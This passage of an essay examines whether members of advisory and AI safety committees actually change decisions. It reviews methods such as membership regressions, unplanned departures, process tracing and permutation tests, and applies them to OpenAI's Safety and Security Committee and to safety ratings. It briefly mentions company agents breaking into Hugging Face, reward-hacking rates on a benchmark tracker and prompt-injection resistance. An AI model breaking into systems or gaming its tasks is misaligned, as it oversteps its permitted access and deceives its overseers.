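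Advisers' average politics shifted with the president's, though they should have stayed roughly constant if appointing officials had applied the law's fair-balance rule in the same way under every president. A change in the president's politics from Barack Obama's to George W. Bush's, about one point on a scale based on votes in Congress, was associated with new appointees scoring 0.611 points more conservative. That is nearly the distance between Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator, and Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a former chair of the Democratic National Committee. Feinstein and Hemel found no comparable link between appointees' politics and those of the current Congress or the Congress that had created the committee.

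The sample averages roughly one person per committee, which is too few to tell whether any particular committee was balanced. It also measures only partisan balance, so a committee of four Democratic and four Republican chip executives would count as perfectly balanced.

Feinstein and Hemel then tested their suspicion that political appointees turn to outside advisory committees when they distrust their own civil servants. They used estimates of the politics of each department's senior civil servants, drawn from a 2007 and 2008 survey, and compared how often departments created and convened policy committees under presidents of each party.

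| Department's civil servants | Difference under a Republican president compared with a Democratic one | 95% confidence interval | Average department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively liberal | 0.33 more new policy committees a year | 0.01 to 0.68 more | 1.4 |
| Relatively liberal | 14.4 more meetings a year | 2.8 to 27.5 more | 24.1 |
| Relatively conservative | 6.8 fewer meetings a year | 1.1 to 13.0 fewer | 24.1 |

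The figures for meetings are the most convincing, because the differences are large and go in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. The estimate for new committees is only just distinguishable from zero. Feinstein and Hemel also tested whether agencies use committees more when Congress is hostile, after public criticism, or when money is short, and found almost no evidence that they do. Of 18 estimates concerning budgets and workload, two were significant at the lenient 10% level, about as many as chance alone would produce.

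These results suggest that selection effects are common, since officials tend to pick advisers who share the president's politics and to consult them most when civil servants don't. But the committees could still affect policy. A defence secretary who distrusts his generals may need outsiders to give him information or a public justification for a policy, and he might abandon the policy without them. The advisers would then be a cause of the policy, even though the person who appointed them could have predicted their views.

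### Estimating what other members would have done

Nobody can observe how a board would have voted with different directors, so researchers need a substitute for that comparison. Each of the usual methods depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

| Method | What it compares | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on changes in membership | The same bodies before and after their members change | No other influence on a body's decisions changed along with its members |
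| Comparison across bodies | Bodies with and without a certain kind of member | The bodies are otherwise alike, or the researcher has measured every difference that matters |
| Unplanned departures | Results before and after a sudden death or illness | The timing of the departure has nothing to do with the results |
| Tracking recommendations | What a panel advised and what officials did | Officials would not have done it without the advice |
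| Process tracing | The steps that led to one decision | The records are honest and reasonably complete |

A regression on changes in membership might use this equation:

Dᵢₜ = aᵢ + bₜ + βEᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

D is the number of days by which company i delayed releases in period t, and E is the share of technical experts on its board. The term a captures lasting differences between companies, such as an unusually cautious culture, b captures events that affect the whole industry, and e is the unexplained remainder. β is the estimated effect of having more experts. The equation can't separate that effect from an event that hits only one company and changes both its board and its behaviour. Christiano joined OpenAI's board about two months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, so β would include caution that the attack, rather than his appointment, may have caused.

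Researchers can partly check whether a hidden factor explains both who is appointed and what policy follows. Li, Xi and Yao (2018), in *Leaders' Education and Economic Liberalization*, found that countries were more likely to liberalize their economies under better-educated leaders, especially those who had studied economics or natural science. They used data on more than 140 countries and tested whether a hidden factor could have produced both the educated leaders and the reforms. At a company, researchers could check whether delays became more common before the expert arrived. If they did, something else probably started the change.

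Most research on bank boards, digitally savvy boards and central bank governors relies on comparisons across institutions. The main objection to all of it is that the institutions may have chosen members who suited their plans.

Studying unplanned departures answers part of that objection. Countries often replace their leaders because the economy is doing badly, so a change in growth afterward may have little to do with the new leader. A heart attack is much less likely to depend on the economy. *Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2011) uses data on more than 1,000 political leaders from 1875 to 2004 and focuses on those who left office because of natural death or terminal illness. Growth fell by 0.713 percentage points after the departure of a leader with a postgraduate education, compared with 0.05 points after that of a leader without one, according to the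 main figures quoted in a 2011 blog post, *Do educated leaders matter?*

This is good evidence that the leaders mattered, but weaker evidence that their education did. The timing of their deaths was more or less random, but which leaders had postgraduate degrees was not. Leaders with doctorates may also be more patient or come to power in better-run countries. Similarly, if a board became careless after its only machine-learning researcher died, losing her stubbornness might have mattered more than losing her knowledge of test scores.

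Company boards seldom lose members this way. The closest case in frontier AI is probably the economist Larry Summers, who left OpenAI's board over his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein, which had nothing to do with AI safety. But a single departure can't show what difference economists make on average.

Tracking recommendations takes less work, and panels tend to publish the results. Feinstein and Hemel mention that in 2015 the Transportation Security Administration adopted 26 of 28 recommendations from its aviation security committee. That 93% rate may overstate the committee's influence, since the committee may have recommended what the agency already planned to do, or dropped ideas it expected the agency to refuse. A more useful measure would be how often officials adopted advice they had previously opposed.

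In 2001, the Environmental Protection Agency under George W. Bush adopted the Clinton administration's stricter limit for arsenic in drinking water, after an advisory committee confirmed the findings of the agency's career staff. The committee may well have helped persuade the agency's head, who had asked for its opinion. But the staff had already reached the same conclusion, so the committee's members probably contributed credibility more than new knowledge.

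### Following one decision through the records

Process tracing means reconstructing a decision from minutes, drafts, emails and testimony to find out who knew what and when. Feinstein and Hemel did this for a Pentagon committee on women in the armed forces. In April 1993 the head of the Air Force told the committee that letting women fly bombers and fighters would be a mistake. The committee recommended opening combat aviation to women immediately, and Les Aspin, the defence secretary, adopted the substance of its advice within days.

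The order of events is consistent with the committee having influenced Aspin's decision, but he might have made the same decision without it, because he had criticised the exclusion of women from combat when he was in Congress.

The committee's influence is more plausible in a dispute five years later, when two panels gave the defence secretary, William Cohen, conflicting advice. One panel, led by the former Republican senator Nancy Kassebaum Baker, had proposed separating men and women during basic training. The committee on women found in its own report that most service members wanted more integration. Cohen rejected most of the Kassebaum Baker panel's proposals and cited the committee's report when he announced his decision. Even so, officials sometimes decide first and then cite whichever report agrees with them.

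How strongly a document supports a claim depends on how likely the document would be to exist if the claim were false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the researcher on the five-member board caused a delay to the ambiguous model. The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if she caused the delay | Chance of finding it if she didn't | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
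|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes show that she attended the meeting before the decision | 99% | 60% | 62% | 2% |
| Drafts show that managers dropped a planned launch after she asked about repeated attempts | 40% | 2% | 95% | 38% |

Attendance records can therefore help rule out a claim of influence but are weak evidence for one, because directors attend most meetings whether or not they influence anything. The drafts would nearly settle the question, but failing to find them proves little if the company doesn't keep or release them. A journalist who can get only one document should ask for the managers' proposal from before the meeting.

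Testimony is less reliable than minutes, because people remember their own role favourably and are sometimes trying to win a lawsuit. It is most useful when it goes against the speaker's interest. For example, when Ilya Sutskever testified that OpenAI's board had rushed Sam Altman's dismissal, he was criticising a process he had taken part in.

### Too few companies

Comparing companies would be the obvious way to study safety committees, but there are hardly any to compare. If there were six, and three had committees with technical experts, the clearest possible result would be that those three were the most cautious.

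A permutation test measures how easily chance could make the three companies with expert committees the three most cautious of the six. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, and only one picks the three most cautious. The one-sided p-value, the chance of a result at least this favourable if the committees made no difference, is therefore 1/20, or 5%. If the researcher would also have published the opposite result, the p-value is 10%. It is also 10% if one company with an expert committee ranks fourth in caution instead of third.

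In practice the problem is worse, because the companies don't divide so neatly. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has two machine-learning researchers, while Anthropic's safety and risk committee has none. If OpenAI were the only one of the six companies with an expert committee, the p-value would be 1/6, or about 17%, even if it ranked first on every measure.

Adding three more companies would lower the p-value for perfect separation to 1/126, if four of the nine had expert committees. But the additions would probably be Chinese or European developers, which work under different laws and at different levels of capability, so the comparison would be less fair. Counting 60 releases instead of six companies wouldn't help much either, because ten releases by one company share the same chief executive, culture and, usually, committee.

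With so few companies, researchers could also find a "significant" result just by testing several outcomes. If they tested six unrelated measures of caution and the committees had no effect, at least one measure would still have a 26% chance of separating the companies perfectly in the expected direction.

### Selection effects and secrecy

Even a sample of 1,000 companies would not solve the problem of selection effects. In a hypothetical sample of 100 companies, half are cautious and half are bold. Forty of the cautious companies put an expert on the board, but only ten of the bold ones do. Cautious companies delay 70% of risky releases and bold ones delay 30%, with or without an expert.

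The 50 companies with experts would delay 62% of risky releases on average, because 40 of them are cautious, and the 50 without experts would delay 38%. A researcher who didn't know which companies were cautious might credit the experts with the entire gap of 24 percentage points.

The bias can also run the other way. OpenAI formed the SSC after senior safety researchers left. If companies mostly recruit experts when they are in trouble, experts will be correlated with accidents even if they don't cause them.

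To separate an expert's influence from a company's existing attitudes, researchers would need to know what the company wanted before the expert arrived, which companies rarely publish. Frontier AI companies also publish nothing like the FDA advisers' voting records, and many release decisions probably never come to a vote.

The information that becomes public isn't a representative sample. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's directors comes from Altman's dismissal and Elon Musk's lawsuit. Open conflicts produce testimony and leaked memos, but there is almost no record when a director quietly persuades a manager to run another test. Studies based on public records will therefore tend to miss the most effective directors if those directors get results without open conflict.

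### Safety ratings as a measure of results

A study of safety committees also needs a way to measure whether companies behave more safely. Published ratings are an imperfect measure because some already include marks for governance. One example is the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01.

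One indicator, "Company Structure & Mandate", covers whether a company's legal structure lets it put safety ahead of profit. The experts' evidence for it included Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's SSC. A finding that companies with such bodies have higher safety scores would therefore be partly circular.

Leaving out the whole governance area is an obvious remedy. The institute publishes a letter grade for each area, and converting the grades to numbers gives rough averages.

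| | All six areas | Without governance | Without governance or safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.46 | 2.40 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.08 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The last column is needed because governance also affects the safety framework grades. When grading the frameworks, reviewers criticised Meta for giving its board no power over deployment decisions, and xAI for having no advisory, audit or oversight body.

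Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks by about a quarter without the governance grade. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is less than a tenth of a point without both areas, and lowering one of OpenAI's four remaining grades by a single step would erase it. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a deployment against the executives' wishes. So a company with a clear veto on paper scores about the same as one without a clear veto. This gives little support for vetoes, but the grades are too rough for it to be strong evidence against them.

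The index has a more basic limitation for questions about composition, because its evidence on company structure covers what the Trust and the SSC can do but hardly anything about what their members know. Replacing every member of both bodies with people who had no experience of safety testing might have left every grade unchanged. The evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, three months before Christiano joined the SSC. The entry on Anthropic repeats one from summer 2025, although directors chosen by the Trust first became a majority of the board in April 2026.

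The reviewers are also a small panel, and its composition could affect the grades. The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments. It keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much they agreed. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Answering shows some openness, but it is a strange measure of safety.

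Tests of how models behave avoid scoring governance itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, that covers 17 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well without really doing the task), at 0.8%, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it was reading. A researcher could therefore make either company's oversight look better by choosing the benchmark.

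Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's SSC, is also Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, so OpenAI's good result in the start-up's evaluation can't serve as independent evidence that his committee works. The result may still be entirely deserved, and Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Models' behaviour is also only indirect evidence about a committee's decisions, because it depends mostly on engineers whom the committee may never meet. A much more direct measure would be how many releases a committee delayed and what testers found during those delays.

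### Five questions for any claim

Readers can test a claim about composition with five questions, even though most such claims will never get a proper statistical study. A clear failure on any one question is enough to reject the claim.

**Did the members differ from their likely replacements?** The right comparison is with the people the same appointer would otherwise have chosen, not with an ideal panel. If Trump had left Mark Zuckerberg off PCAST, he would probably have picked another executive rather than a union leader. Feinstein and Hemel's findings suggest that most presidents' second choices would share the politics of their first.

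**Did the members have power?** A charter, contract or statute usually sets out formal powers. Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?* describes a study by economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who found that growth varied 31% more than normal after national leaders died unexpectedly. The effect seemed largely absent in democracies, where legislatures and courts limit what leaders can do. Likewise, a brilliant new member of a weak panel should change less than an average new member of a strong one. Informal power, such as being able to phone the president, also counts, but a claim based on it is about the member's access rather than their seat on the panel.

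Members can't use their expertise on results that nobody shows them. It is still unclear whether the SSC knew about the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Showing that composition explains a policy requires evidence that a member asked a question, wrote a draft, objected or voted. If managers instead dropped a plan because they expected a refusal, the evidence has to come from the managers, for example a memo in which one of them wrote that the committee would never accept the test results.

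The hardest question, which popular accounts often skip, is whether the body would have made the same decision without these members. It can help to look at how similar bodies with different members responded to the same pressure, and at what this body did before the members arrived, such as OpenAI's August pause before Christiano joined.

The questions work best on a precise claim. "Tech billionaires run AI policy" is too vague to disprove, but each of the claims below is about particular people and a particular decision.

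| | PCAST's executives shaped the AI Action Plan of July 2025 | The SSC's AI researchers stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Different from likely replacements? | Probably not very | Yes, in technical expertise |
| Power? | No, the council had no members yet | Yes, over releases |
| Knew in time? | Not as a council | Probably, but nothing public confirms it |
| Acted? | Not as a council | Unknown |
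| Would it have come anyway? | Yes | Quite likely, since managers themselves said that the model fell short |

The dates, which take five minutes to check, are enough to rule out the claim about PCAST. The claim about the SSC could still be true, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

A claim that depends on several conditions can be unlikely even if each condition is fairly likely. If each of the five conditions has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is about 33% (0.8⁵).

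Companies and governments could make the last two questions much easier to answer by recording what managers propose before a committee meets and what they decide afterward. Confidentiality is a good reason to delay publishing these records, but not to withhold them forever. The Federal Reserve releases full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, even though what its members say can move markets. An AI committee could probably publish most of its records after one or two years, once the models it discussed are out of date.
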